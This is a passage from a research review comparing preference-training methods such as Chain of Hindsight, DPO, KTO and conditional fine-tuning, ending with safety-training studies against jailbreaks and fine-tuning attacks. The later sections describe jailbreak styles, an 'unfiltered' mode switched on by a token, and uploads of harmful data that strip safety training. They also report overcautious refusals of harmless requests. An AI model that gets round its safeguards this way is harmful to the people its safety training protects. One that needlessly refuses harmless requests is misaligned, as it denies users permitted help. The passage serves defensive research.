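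The baselines included training on good responses only, conditional fine-tuning with a single tagged answer per example, and RLHF. Another baseline, unlikelihood training, trains the model to imitate good responses and directly lowers the probability of bad ones. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons that each side won; the rest were ties.

| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost |
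|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| Good-only training | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Chain of Hindsight beat every method it was compared with. Excluding ties, raters preferred it to conditional fine-tuning in 59% of summary comparisons and 62% of dialogue comparisons, and to good-only training in 61% and 67%. Its lead over conditional fine-tuning was only slightly smaller than its lead over good-only training, which suggests that tagged bad responses added little by themselves, especially for summaries. This inference is indirect because raters never compared conditional fine-tuning with good-only training.

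The experiments also don't include training on good and bad responses mixed without labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels. Unlikelihood training, which uses bad responses differently, shows that they can hurt. It did about as badly as the original model on summaries and slightly worse than it on dialogue.

In the summary ratings, Chain of Hindsight led RLHF by about 7 points on accuracy (38.7% to 31.8%) and 20 on coverage (49.2% to 28.9%). Longer summaries naturally cover more, and the paper doesn't report a comparison at equal length. Three of its four sample summaries are longer than those from GPT-J, the original model. For a post about getting fit, GPT-J mentioned the writer's apology, the unaffordable gym and the lack of a pull-up bar. The Chain of Hindsight model also included the confusion about diet, the fear of obsessive calorie counting and the uncertain goals,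 but used more than two and a half times as many words. Its summary is better, but it's hard to tell from the ratings how often extra length was enough to win.

Chain of Hindsight also scored highest on an automatic measure of word overlap with the Reddit users' own summaries. RLHF came second, and conditional fine-tuning was a close third.

In another test, raters compared LLaMA models on questions from conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared. Chain of Hindsight, trained on the public preference data, did about as well as Koala, a model trained on those conversations. Good-only training and conditional fine-tuning on the same preference data fell well behind. Because these two methods and Chain of Hindsight started from the same data and model, the result supports pairing the answers.

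### Weak points in the dialogue and RLHF comparisons

The researchers trained the RLHF model themselves using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tuned both PPO and the reward model for the best results they could get. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight won 60% of untied comparisons against this RLHF model and 61% against a model trained only on good responses. If reinforcement learning had worked well, the RLHF model should have been the stronger opponent. The result shows an advantage over this particular RLHF model, but a better-tuned one might have closed the gap.

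The automatic dialogue measure tested whether each model could identify which of two conversations people had preferred. Chain of Hindsight was the most accurate, followed by RLHF, and conditional fine-tuning beat good-only training. The measure didn't test the models' own replies, and a model can recognize the better of two finished conversations without being able to write one as good.

The human raters judged generated replies, but not in live conversations. Liu and colleagues took existing dialogues that raters had liked and replaced each of the assistant's turns with their model's output. They left the human turns unchanged, although these had been written in response to different replies. If the original assistant had suggested a lentil soup and the new model suggests an omelette, the next human message may still ask how long to boil the lentils. This mismatch affects every model in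 the comparison, but it makes the conversations less natural and may help explain why about 40% of the comparisons with trained models other than the unlikelihood model ended in ties. The ratings also don't measure how a model handles a user who reacts to what it actually wrote.

An outside test on the Anthropic data gave a much less favourable result. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) compared several methods on LLaMA-7B. The table gives scores from a reward model not used in training, and BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with reference replies.

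| Method | Reward, one set on harmlessness | Reward, all four sets | BLEU, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.16 | 38.94 | 13.13 |
| Good-only training | 55.96 | 48.83 | 21.80 |
| RLHF | 55.05 | 48.93 | 21.19 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 45.47 | 45.00 | 24.06 |

Chain of Hindsight scored below both good-only training and DPO (52.75) overall, although its wording was closest to the reference replies. The drop was largest on harmlessness, where Chain of Hindsight did worse than the original model. But the 75 raters had preferred its dialogues to RLHF's by a wider margin on harmlessness (40.3% to 20.9%) than on helpfulness (33.4% to 25.8%).

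The two tests used different base models, and a reward model's scores can differ from people's ratings. The second test also came from researchers who were promoting their own method and had little reason to tune Chain of Hindsight carefully. The same concern applies to RLHF in the first test. Still, the disagreement is too large to treat the original ratings as settled. Chain of Hindsight also scored well below ordinary tagged training in the calculator experiments.

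### Wording, model size and repeated requests

To test whether the varied templates helped, Liu and colleagues trained another model with only the plain good and bad labels. Raters found no difference in 74.3% of summary comparisons. They preferred the model trained with varied templates in 15.1% and the one with plain labels in 10.6%. The paper's text gives these two figures as 14.1% and 11.6%, so the lead is either 4.5 or 2.5 points. The plain-label model still beat RLHF by 42.4% to 32.1%, a lead of about 10 points, compared with the full method's lead of 14.5 points over RLHF.

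This agrees with the math experiments, where random strings worked as well as real words. The labels and the paired answers seem to account for most of the improvement, and descriptive phrases add little.

Model size mattered more. On summaries, smaller models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with good-only training, and only larger models did better with it. A small model may lack the capacity to represent both good and bad answers and the relation between them, while good-only training requires it to learn just one kind. The math experiments showed the opposite trend, perhaps because a weaker model has more to gain from imitating GPT-3.5's reasoning.

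An appendix test comes closest to using what the model learns from the paired texts. The researchers first asked for a summary, then for "a good and accurate summary", and finally for "a better and more accurate" one, leaving the earlier summaries in the prompt. The Chain of Hindsight model's summaries overlapped more with the reference summaries after each new request. The RLHF model did well on the first request but didn't improve after that. Liu and colleagues conclude that the RLHF model can't understand what people intend.

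A simpler explanation is that only the Chain of Hindsight model had trained on texts in which a better summary follows a worse one. The formula for a visible first answer predicts this kind of improvement, and the result suggests the model learned something from the comparison. That ability isn't used when the model is prompted with a single positive phrase, as it normally is. A fairer test would also train the RLHF model to revise summaries and ask human raters whether the third attempt was better than the first.

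### Ratings from a chatbot's own users

Paid raters are expensive, but a public chatbot can collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from anyone, and these ratings could supply the two instructions directly. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used such ratings from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public in the United States. They trained its successor, BlenderBot 3x, by penalizing bad replies instead of tagging them, so their results show how reliable the tags would be but don't measure the effect of a good instruction.

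Paid workers checked a sample of replies, including some that users had not rated. They judged 89.7% of the liked replies good, compared with 82.5% of the unrated ones. They also judged many disliked replies good, including 38.4% of those that users had called off topic and 53.2% of those they had called nonsensical. When each reason is weighted by how often users gave it, the workers judged about half of all disliked replies good.

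As a rough estimate from these figures, a model trained with tagging that learned both groups perfectly would give bad replies about 10% of the time under the good instruction and 51% under the bad one. Most of that gap would come from how poor the disliked replies are. The deployed chatbot, without any selection, gave bad replies 17% of the time, so always using the good instruction would prevent only about 7 bad replies in a hundred. The estimate assumes that the rated replies resemble the rest, but users chose which replies to rate and rated fewer than one in twenty.

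Xu and colleagues found that the raw ratings were of limited use for their method as well. They scored versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with a classifier that estimated the share of good replies:

| Training data added | Estimated good replies | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All chatbot replies, unlabeled | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| User ratings, with a penalty for bad replies | 85.1% | 15.22 |
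| Classifier's good replies only | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Classifier's good replies, with a penalty for bad ones | 90.4% | 17.48 |

The classifier was trained on paid workers' judgements as well as user ratings, and relabeling the replies with it helped far more than adding the users' own labels. Once the good replies were in the training data, penalizing the bad ones raised the first score by only 0.1 points, though it brought the model's replies closer to experts' replies. The same classifier selected the training replies and scored the results, which may exaggerate the gain from relabeling.

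The researchers repeated the process three times for the full 175-billion-parameter model, labeling new replies and training on them each time. Paid workers then judged 5.6% of its replies bad, down from 14.7% for BlenderBot 3. The first round had reduced the rate to 11.3%, so more than half of the improvement came from repeating the process. The change was smaller among live users, who gave a thumbs-down to 1.40% of replies instead of 1.63%.

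Later work with user feedback also had noisy labels. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed results from training models toward replies that got positive feedback and away from those that got negative feedback. Training on replies from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, clearly improved both models tested.

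## Head-to-head comparisons with preference optimization

Chain of Hindsight's reported wins over RLHF were against an RLHF model trained by the same researchers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had less at stake in how conditional fine-tuning performed, because in *KTO* they tested it as one of several existing methods while developing a different one of their own. It never beat DPO or an offline form of reinforcement learning, and it clearly lost on the two largest models. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite ranking in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, but the version that won differs a lot from the one that lost in 2024.

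### Lowering a response's probability or tagging it

DPO learns from pairs of responses. Let p₀ be the model before training and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is

loss = − log σ( β · log [p(y_good | x) / p₀(y_good | x)] − β · log [p(y_bad | x) / p₀(y_bad | x)] )

Each update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The push weakens as the gap between them grows. A smaller value of the constant β lets the model drift further from p₀.

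PPO normally generates new responses during training and scores them. The offline form in this comparison instead uses responses that people have already compared, giving each preferred one a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1. A negative reward lowers the probability of the response's tokens. Clipping stops the reward from moving a token's probability further once it has fallen to a quarter of its original value or risen to four times that value.

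For each rejected response, conditional fine-tuning adds −log p(y_bad | x, bad) to the loss. This makes the response more likely after the bad instruction, but no term directly makes it less likely after the good one. Its probability after the good instruction falls only when training makes good responses to the same or similar prompts more likely. If a prompt has a rejected response but no preferred one, offline PPO still lowers the rejected response's probability, whereas conditional fine-tuning does not train the model on that prompt under the good instruction.

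The methods also differ in how strongly they favour the better answer. Suppose two answers are equally common and raters prefer the first with probability p. By Bayes' rule, conditional fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer by p / (1 − p). Ethayarajh and colleagues show that minimising the DPO loss multiplies them by (p / (1 − p)) to the power 1/β. The two agree at β = 1, but the usual setting is β = 0.1, which gives the tenth power. If raters prefer the first answer 70% of the time, conditional fine-tuning produces it 70% of the time, while DPO's optimum favours it by about 4,800 to 1. Real training moves towards that optimum but usually stops well short of it.

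This strength is a drawback when the raters are wrong. If 55% of them prefer the worse of two equally likely answers, a model at DPO's optimum produces the worse answer 88% of the time. Lowering a response's probability also doesn't determine which other responses become more likely, and some of those may be even worse.

### Seven models and one judge

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Every method used the same three preference datasets: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the OpenAssistant conversations and SHP, a collection of Reddit answers. For conditional fine-tuning, they used control tokens as the two instructions.

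GPT-4 compared each model's response with the response that ordinary supervised fine-tuning would have used as its target, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. A win rate of 50% therefore meant that a model matched the targets in quality. The targets were acceptable but not always the best available, so a model could do better than 50%.

DPO and offline PPO did at least as well as conditional fine-tuning at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models trained with DPO or offline PPO reached 50%. Up to 7 billion parameters, no method gained much over supervised fine-tuning alone, although Ethayarajh and colleagues expect larger gains when the fine-tuning data is less similar to the preference data.

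Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest. Its rewards of +1 and −1 carry the same information as the good and bad tokens. Conditional fine-tuning must therefore have lost at 13 billion parameters because of how training used the labels, not because it lacked information about which response was better.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses doesn't fully explain the gap either. A fourth method, SLiC, also pushes the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses apart, up to a set margin, and adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss, but it ended up in the weaker group with conditional fine-tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the losses. DPO and PPO value a response relative to a reference point and give diminishing credit for further gains, much as people do in the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary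 gambles. That may be right, but four methods are too few to rule out other explanations.

### How much the comparison can detect

The non-significant results at smaller sizes do not rule out real differences. The code library behind the study, ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, includes an example evaluation with 512 generated responses. With that many comparisons per model, two win rates near 50% must differ by about 6 points to be significant. In most of the math and question-answering experiments, the instruction added only one to three points, though these were points of accuracy, not win rate.

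GPT-4 is also an imperfect substitute for human judges. In a separate test on 214 prompts, human judges gave a model trained with KTO a win rate of 72.9% and one trained with DPO 62.1%, a wider gap than GPT-4's 65.2% and 60.0%. They agreed with GPT-4 on 68.7% of the KTO comparisons and 65.9% of the DPO comparisons. Independent choices with the same win rates would agree on about 57% and 52%. The human judges didn't evaluate conditional fine-tuning.

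A more serious concern is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. To keep their results comparable with earlier work on DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate, 0.0000005, for every method. They found that KTO, their own method, works best at two to ten times DPO's best rate. They report no such search for conditional fine-tuning, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning and often uses a higher rate. Its control tokens also start with no meaning, so small updates may leave them poorly learned. They worked more on offline PPO, trying different clipping ranges and redesigning the part of the model that estimates future reward.

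ContextualAI released conditionally fine-tuned models at all seven sizes, with and without earlier supervised fine-tuning, so anyone could check how much worse the models get under the bad token. A small drop would suggest that the tokens were undertrained, and a large one would suggest that conditioning worked but wasn't strong enough.

KTO is a direct alternative to conditional fine-tuning because it can train on the same data, needing only a good or bad label for each response. It raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, with smaller updates for responses that are already very likely or very unlikely compared with the original model. For Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, KTO raised the GSM8K math score from 39.0% to 53.5%, while DPO reached 40.0%. KTO still reached 50.0% using only one response from each pair. When the researchers changed the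 loss so that updates no longer shrank for bad responses that remained too likely, the score fell to 42.5%. They didn't run conditional fine-tuning on this test.

### Five grades and goals in words

Li and colleagues start from Quark's method, with five equal score groups and a control token for each, but train on one fixed set of responses instead of repeatedly sampling new ones.

They then make two changes. First, they turn each group into a threshold. A response in the fourth group scores above the fourth threshold and every lower one, so it can appear in training several times with different goals. They keep only thresholds above the median score. Second, they replace the tokens with words, such as "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80."

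They tested four combinations on three tasks:

- For non-toxic writing, the model answered 85,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the answers.
- For code, they used 20,000 solutions from Mercury, a set of Python problems. Its efficiency score compares a program's speed with reference solutions and gives 0 to a program that fails.
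- For recommendation, the model predicted which CD or record an Amazon customer would like, using ratings from 1 to 5.

The baselines included DPO, KTO and good-only training on the best-scoring quarter of responses. The table gives code results in percent for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the highest toxicity among five answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Training | Qwen: solved | Qwen: efficiency | Llama: solved | Llama: efficiency | Llama: worst toxicity |
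|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-only | 72.3 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 51.5 | 0.113 |
| DPO | 67.5 | 49.8 | 63.0 | 50.7 | 0.119 |
| KTO | 68.5 | 51.2 | 63.9 | 52.1 | 0.117 |
| Groups, tokens | 71.8 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 50.1 | 0.112 |
| Groups, words | 73.1 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 51.4 | 0.109 |
| Thresholds, tokens | 76.4 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 0.107 |
| Thresholds, words | 77.7 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 61.0 | 0.104 |

The full method came first in every column. The strongest baseline for Qwen on code was supervised fine-tuning that weights examples by reward, with 73.4% solved and an efficiency of 60.2. On recommendation with Llama, the full method had a ranking score of 1.49%, compared with 0.86% for good-only training, which is a large relative gain, but all the scores are very low.

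The groups-with-tokens method is the closest to ordinary conditional fine-tuning, and its results are much less impressive. With Llama, it roughly tied with good-only training and DPO on code and did slightly better than DPO on toxicity. With Qwen, it beat good-only training by 8.7 points on efficiency, but the whole gain came from easy problems, where it scored 89.3 against 67.3, and it scored slightly lower on medium and hard problems.

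### Filtering explains much of the gain

Li and colleagues argue that asking for a score above a threshold teaches the model to aim higher, whereas asking for the top group teaches it to imitate that group's average. They acknowledge that the top threshold and the top group contain exactly the same responses, and attribute the benefit to what the model learns from the other thresholds through its shared parameters. They also prove that a model that closely imitates its examples will score close to their average. If scores run from 0 to 1, the model's expected score on the training prompts is within √(ε/2) of that average, where ε measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the examples. At ε = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1.

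Their own test of the median filter points to a simpler explanation. With five equal groups, the filter leaves two thresholds, at the 60th and 80th percentiles. The bottom 60% of responses meet neither of them and drop out of training. The filter also changes how often the model practises the goal it will get at test time. Counting examples gives the shares in this table, beside Qwen's results with control tokens:

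| What the tokens mark | Share of examples with the test-time goal | Solved | Efficiency | Worst toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five thresholds | 1/15 | 69.4 | 63.4 | 0.173 |
| Five groups | 1/5 | 71.8 | 65.0 | 0.134 |
| Two thresholds above the median | 1/3 | 76.4 | 67.6 | 0.125 |

Without the filter, thresholds did worse than plain groups on all three measures. Results improved as the share of responses filtered out rose, which suggests that much of the advantage came from removing poor responses and concentrating on the goal that mattered. Li and colleagues don't report results for plain groups with the lower groups removed, so thresholds may still help. The winning method trains on good and very good responses, so it is weak evidence for keeping bad ones.

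This experiment is better evidence that an instruction can help. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen on the better responses, repeated as in the threshold method, but without goals. This model solved 72.7% of the problems with an efficiency of 59.8. Adding threshold tokens raised these figures by 3.7 and 7.8 points, and using words instead raised them by 5.0 and 11.6. These gains are larger than in the math experiments.

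The wording accounts for less of the improvement than the choice of goals. For Qwen, replacing group tokens with words added about one point on each code measure, which is close to the variation between runs. With thresholds, words added 1.3 points to the share of problems solved and 3.8 to efficiency for Qwen, and 3.2 and 5.7 for Llama. Shortening the goals to the name of the score and the number kept most of this benefit.

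The wording of the instructions made no clear difference in the math experiments. With only two labels, a model gains little from their meaning, but numbers let it relate one threshold to another. A written goal can also include a threshold that never appeared in training. Setting it slightly above the highest training threshold improved results a little, but setting it much higher made them worse.

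Sampling new responses helped more than the wording of the instructions. In the same study, the full Quark method, which samples repeatedly, solved 81.3% of the problems with an efficiency of 73.0, close to PPO with newly generated responses (82.6% and 71.9). Both produced less toxic text than the best offline method. Quark took 20.8 hours to train on code, compared with 12.4 for the method that states thresholds in words. These results suggest that conditioning on quality can perform about as well as reinforcement learning when the model keeps generating and grading its own responses.

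### Why the rankings differ

For ordinary conditional fine-tuning, the two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Ethayarajh and colleagues found no significant gap from DPO below 13 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found roughly a tie on code with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues tested nothing larger, so their results don't contradict the losses to DPO at 13 and 30 billion. However, matching the studies by parameter count is misleading because Llama 3.1 is far more capable than the first Llama models of similar size. If the gap depends on capability, it should perhaps have appeared in Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model.

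The main conflict is in the results for Qwen on code, where DPO and KTO did worse than even good-only training. This is probably partly because "bad" meant different things in the code and chat data. Many of the low-scoring Mercury solutions were presumably correct but slow. Training that lowers their probability also discourages working code, and DPO and KTO did solve fewer problems. Tagging a slow solution leaves its useful parts available to the model. In the chat data, a rejected reply was often unhelpful or harmful, so suppressing it did less harm.

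The choice of judge also favoured graded goals. Li and colleagues tested each model with the same kind of score that had defined its goals, so forcing the top goal targeted exactly what the test measured. Ethayarajh and colleagues tagged responses according to human preferences but used GPT-4 as the judge, so a model could follow its good token perfectly and still lose where GPT-4's judgments differed from those preferences.

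Each study also had reasons to tune some methods more carefully than others. Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, though they searched five learning rates, up to twenty times DPO's default, and say they followed the baselines' original papers. Ethayarajh and colleagues had no competing version of conditional fine-tuning to promote, but they ran it at a learning rate chosen for DPO. Conditional fine-tuning's losses at 13 billion parameters and above are the strongest evidence against it, and a search over learning rates at those sizes would show how much of the gap remains after tuning.

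## Safe and unsafe answers to the same harmful request

In the experiments so far, good and bad responses mostly differed in quality. The contrast is sharper in safety training, where a model can either refuse a harmful request or help someone do harm. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained models on both kinds of response, under opposing instructions, and after training always added the instruction to be safe. This cut successful attacks by 75% for one model and 67% for another compared with ordinary safety fine-tuning, but only a small part of the improvement came from the unsafe answers.

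### Stating which goal comes first

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks set up a role-play, some dictate the form of the reply, and others add text that a program has optimized against the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks work because fine-tuning trains a model to be helpful and safe without establishing which goal takes priority when the two conflict. The model then refuses blunt harmful questions, which resemble its training examples, but fails to refuse harmful requests that look different.

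Their two instructions state the priority. Safety before helpfulness is the good instruction, and helpfulness before safety is the bad one.

| Request | Instruction | Response in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safety first | Refusal |
| Harmful | Helpfulness first | Unsafe answer |
| Harmless | Either one, at random | The same helpful answer |

The training data contained 10,000 harmless requests, answered by GPT-4, and 500 harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts. ChatGPT wrote the refusals, and Vicuna-13B, an open model, wrote the unsafe answers. Each response began with a short analysis of whether answering would violate the stated priority. ChatGPT also wrote these analyses, which a developer can hide from users.

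Bayes' rule implies that, with enough data, the safety-first instruction should change how the model responds only when a request is harmful. For a harmless request, the instruction carries no information about the response, so every response keeps its ordinary probability. For a harmful request, half of the training responses are refusals, so the instruction doubles the probability of a refusal and reduces the probability of an unsafe answer to zero.

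### Why one instruction might not be enough

If every training prompt includes the instruction to put safety first, the model can ignore that instruction and learn only which requests to refuse, because a sentence that appears in every prompt doesn't help predict the response. When the data contains both instructions, ignoring them raises the loss, as in the babysitting example. Here, splitting probability evenly between refusing and answering adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on each harmful example.

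*Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) shows that models stop following an instruction they never see in training. Gallego used DPO and put the instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. He trained one version of each model only with a prompt asking for harmless answers. He trained another with both that prompt and one describing an "uncensored" assistant, for which the preferred and rejected answers were swapped. Before training, the two models tested followed the uncensored prompt in 85% and 65% of cases. After training with the harmless prompt alone, they followed it in 12% and 0%, and after training with both prompts, in 100% and 96%.

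For a developer who only wants safe answers, the one-sided result is better. Those models gave safe answers at least 96% of the time when the prompt asked for them and mostly stayed safe when it asked for unsafe ones. Teaching a model to use the instruction is worthwhile only if it also helps the model refuse requests that the training examples didn't prepare it for.

### What each part contributed

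Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting 20 harmful questions into each of 50 jailbreak prompts not used in training. A classifier with about 96% accuracy labeled the 1,000 responses. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests only | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 18.7 | 20.3 |
| Full method | 4.6 | 6.6 |
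| Full method without unsafe answers | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Full method without written analysis | 15.1 | 14.4 |

Ordinary safety fine-tuning adds harmful requests paired with refusals, so it corresponds to training on good responses only. Most of the improvement over it depends on the written analysis. Removing the analysis raised the attack success rate by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 7.8 for the larger one, while removing the unsafe answers raised it by only 2.4 and 1.4. The 1.4-point increase is 14 more successful attacks out of 1,000, which could be chance.

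The analysis mattered most for attacks unlike those in training. Attacks that dictated the form of the reply succeeded against the smaller model 42.5% of the time after ordinary safety fine-tuning and 9.4% of the time with the full method. Without the analysis, they succeeded 53.8% of the time, even though the model still learned from both instructions and both kinds of answer.

The opposing instructions worked better against jailbreaks that a program had generated by varying human-written ones. Even without the analysis, they reduced the success rate of these attacks from 27.5% to 2.0% for the smaller model and from 16.5% to zero for the larger one. These attacks made up a fifth of the test but accounted for more than half of the method's improvement without the analysis.

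The experiment has no baseline that combines ordinary safety fine-tuning with the written analysis but omits the instructions. Such a model might have done nearly as well as the full method. The results also don't include how the trained models behave under the helpfulness-first instruction or with no instruction, so they can't show how much protection comes from forcing the instruction at use time.

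Training may be unnecessary for a capable model. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the method that only added a prompt with the safety-first instruction, two worked examples and a request for the analysis. This reduced the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%. It was less effective on weaker models, where the rate fell from 57.8% to 35.0% for Vicuna-7B and from 68.2% to 19.2% for Vicuna-33B.

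### Unfamiliar attacks and harmless questions

The jailbreaks in the training data were mainly role-plays and prompts that claim special privileges for the user. Against other kinds of jailbreak, the full method blocked 19.7 percentage points more attacks than ordinary safety fine-tuning did for the 13B model. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues removed all jailbreaks from the training data and kept only short, plainly harmful requests. Attacks then succeeded 34.0% of the time with their method and 56.8% with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

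Attacks also succeeded less often after training on 100 harmful requests with this method than after ordinary safety fine-tuning on 500.

A second test, with 3,255 requests on nine topics, gave similar results. The attack success rate was 3.5% for the 7B model and 3.6% for the 13B, compared with 12.5% and 13.1% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. Pornography was the only topic on which the full method did worse (24.8% against 21.9% for the 7B model). The scoring counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as unsafe, although some questions in this category were fairly innocent. For example, the model's sensible advice in response to a request for tips on dating apps was counted as a successful attack.

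Helpfulness changed little. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Relative to ordinary safety fine-tuning, the 7B model's win rate fell from 81.0% to 77.0% on one set of 100 questions and from 81.3% to 78.8% on another set of 80. The 13B model lost four points on the first set and gained 2.5 on the second. Each change amounts to two to four questions. The model must also write the analysis, which makes each response slightly slower and more expensive.

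Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program. Ordinary questions don't reveal these needless refusals. Zhang and colleagues measured them only for the version without training. On 250 such questions, the average refusal rate across seven models rose from 23.9% to 36.3%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, reports a similar problem for the newer Llama 3.1 8B. With the prompt, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time on average, but needless refusals rose from 8.0% to 17.6%. Training may reduce this problem because it includes helpful answers to harmless requests under both instructions, but those requests came from a general collection and probably included few that sound dangerous.

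### Three behaviours selected by a token

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to respond to harmful requests with a safe and constructive answer, an unfiltered answer, or a refusal. The unfiltered behaviour was meant for red-teaming, in which a developer's own testers look for weaknesses. A random eight-character string in the system prompt, which they call a magic token, selects the behaviour.

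The base model, Qwen3-8B, wrote all three kinds of response itself. This rules out imitation of a stronger model, a complication in the math experiments. Training used plain supervised fine-tuning on about 11,000 English and 16,500 Chinese prompts, each with three responses, and on ordinary conversations.

The safety score gives full marks for a safe and constructive answer, half marks for a refusal and nothing for an unsafe answer. The table shows averages out of 100 on five English and four Chinese test sets. The fine-tuned models were trained separately for each language.

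| Training | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 78.29 | 73.66 |
| Constructive answers, written alone | 77.55 | 66.60 |
| Constructive answers, written with the other two | 93.03 | 89.13 |
| The same, then DPO | 97.58 | 92.80 |
| All three behaviours, constructive token at use | 97.55 | 95.03 |

Adding the other two behaviours and their tokens to good-only training (the third row) raised the score by 4.5 points in English and 5.9 in Chinese, but the model also trained on three times as many safety examples. Most of the English gain came from one test set, HarmBench, where the score rose from 77.33 to 94.83.

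The way the model wrote the constructive answers made a much larger difference. Training on constructive answers alone gave scores 15.5 points higher in English and 22.5 points higher in Chinese when the model had written all three responses to a request at once than when it had written only the constructive one. Having to make the three responses different may have produced clearer examples of safe behaviour. A developer could get this benefit without training on the unsafe answers.

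Conditional fine-tuning also matched DPO in English and beat it by 2.2 points in Chinese. Each method had its own learning rate, which makes this comparison fairer in one respect than the one by Ethayarajh and colleagues. However, Si and colleagues were promoting their own method and scored it with their own classifier. They checked 2,540 of the classifier's judgements by hand and found 97.5% correct. In a further test, three outside classifiers labelled responses by majority vote. They labelled 97.4% of responses safe for a version trained on both languages, compared with 70.8% for Qwen3-8B.

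Unlike the math experiments, this experiment also tested the model under the bad instruction. On the English test sets, the model gave constructive answers 95.8% of the time and unsafe answers 0.6% of the time when given the constructive token. With the unfiltered token, 67.8% of its answers were unsafe, and many of the safe ones were replies to harmless questions in the test. With the refusal token, it refused 88.6% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach one model to behave in clearly different ways depending on the token.

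### When the instruction is missing or wrong

A system that relies on an added instruction can fail if software leaves it out or inserts the wrong one. Si and colleagues tested both failures on the two-language version:

| System prompt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive token | 97.45 | 95.13 |
| None | 93.97 | 91.51 |
| Random token | 90.83 | 88.27 |

Leaving out the system prompt lowered the score by about 3.5 points, and part of this drop may come from losing a second token, which specified American or Chinese safety rules. Most of the improvement over Qwen3-8B, which was about 19 points in English and 21 in Chinese, remained without any token. A random token lowered the score by almost seven points. The averages don't show whether the model gave more unsafe answers or just refused more often, since both reduce the score.

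Si and colleagues attribute the safe fallback to habits the model inherited from Qwen3-8B. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model scored well above Qwen3-8B even without a token. The model didn't simply average its three behaviours either, because that would have given a score of about 62 in English, judging by the switching test. The constructive behaviour must have spread to prompts without a token. The unfiltered answers may have stayed tied to their token because they differed most from what the model did before fine-tuning.

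A missing instruction does far more damage when the untagged training data is unsafe. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer who uploads 100 harmful examples can undo most of the model's safety training. For Llama 2 7B, the share of harmful questions it answered without refusing rose from 3.27% to 94.91%.

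The defence adds 11 safe examples to the customer's data and puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of each. The company then adds this prompt to every request. Wang, Li and their co-authors also trained a model on the same 11 examples without the secret prompt, and tested both models with and without the prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions answered.

| Safe examples in training | Secret prompt added at use | No secret prompt at use |
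|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 33.09 | 34.91 |
| Tagged with the secret prompt | 3.64 | 26.18 |

Forcing the instruction lowered the rate by 22.5 points in the same model on the same questions. Forcing it had almost no effect on the model that hadn't trained with it, so the improvement comes from the association learned in training. The drop is much larger than the one to three points gained in most of the math and question-answering experiments, probably because the customer's harmful examples had no secret prompt, so its absence came to work as the bad instruction.

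In both experiments, the model's behavior without an instruction depends on the training examples that had no instruction. A developer who wants the model to refuse harmful requests by default could add training examples that pair such requests with refusals and contain no instruction.

### Who can change the instruction

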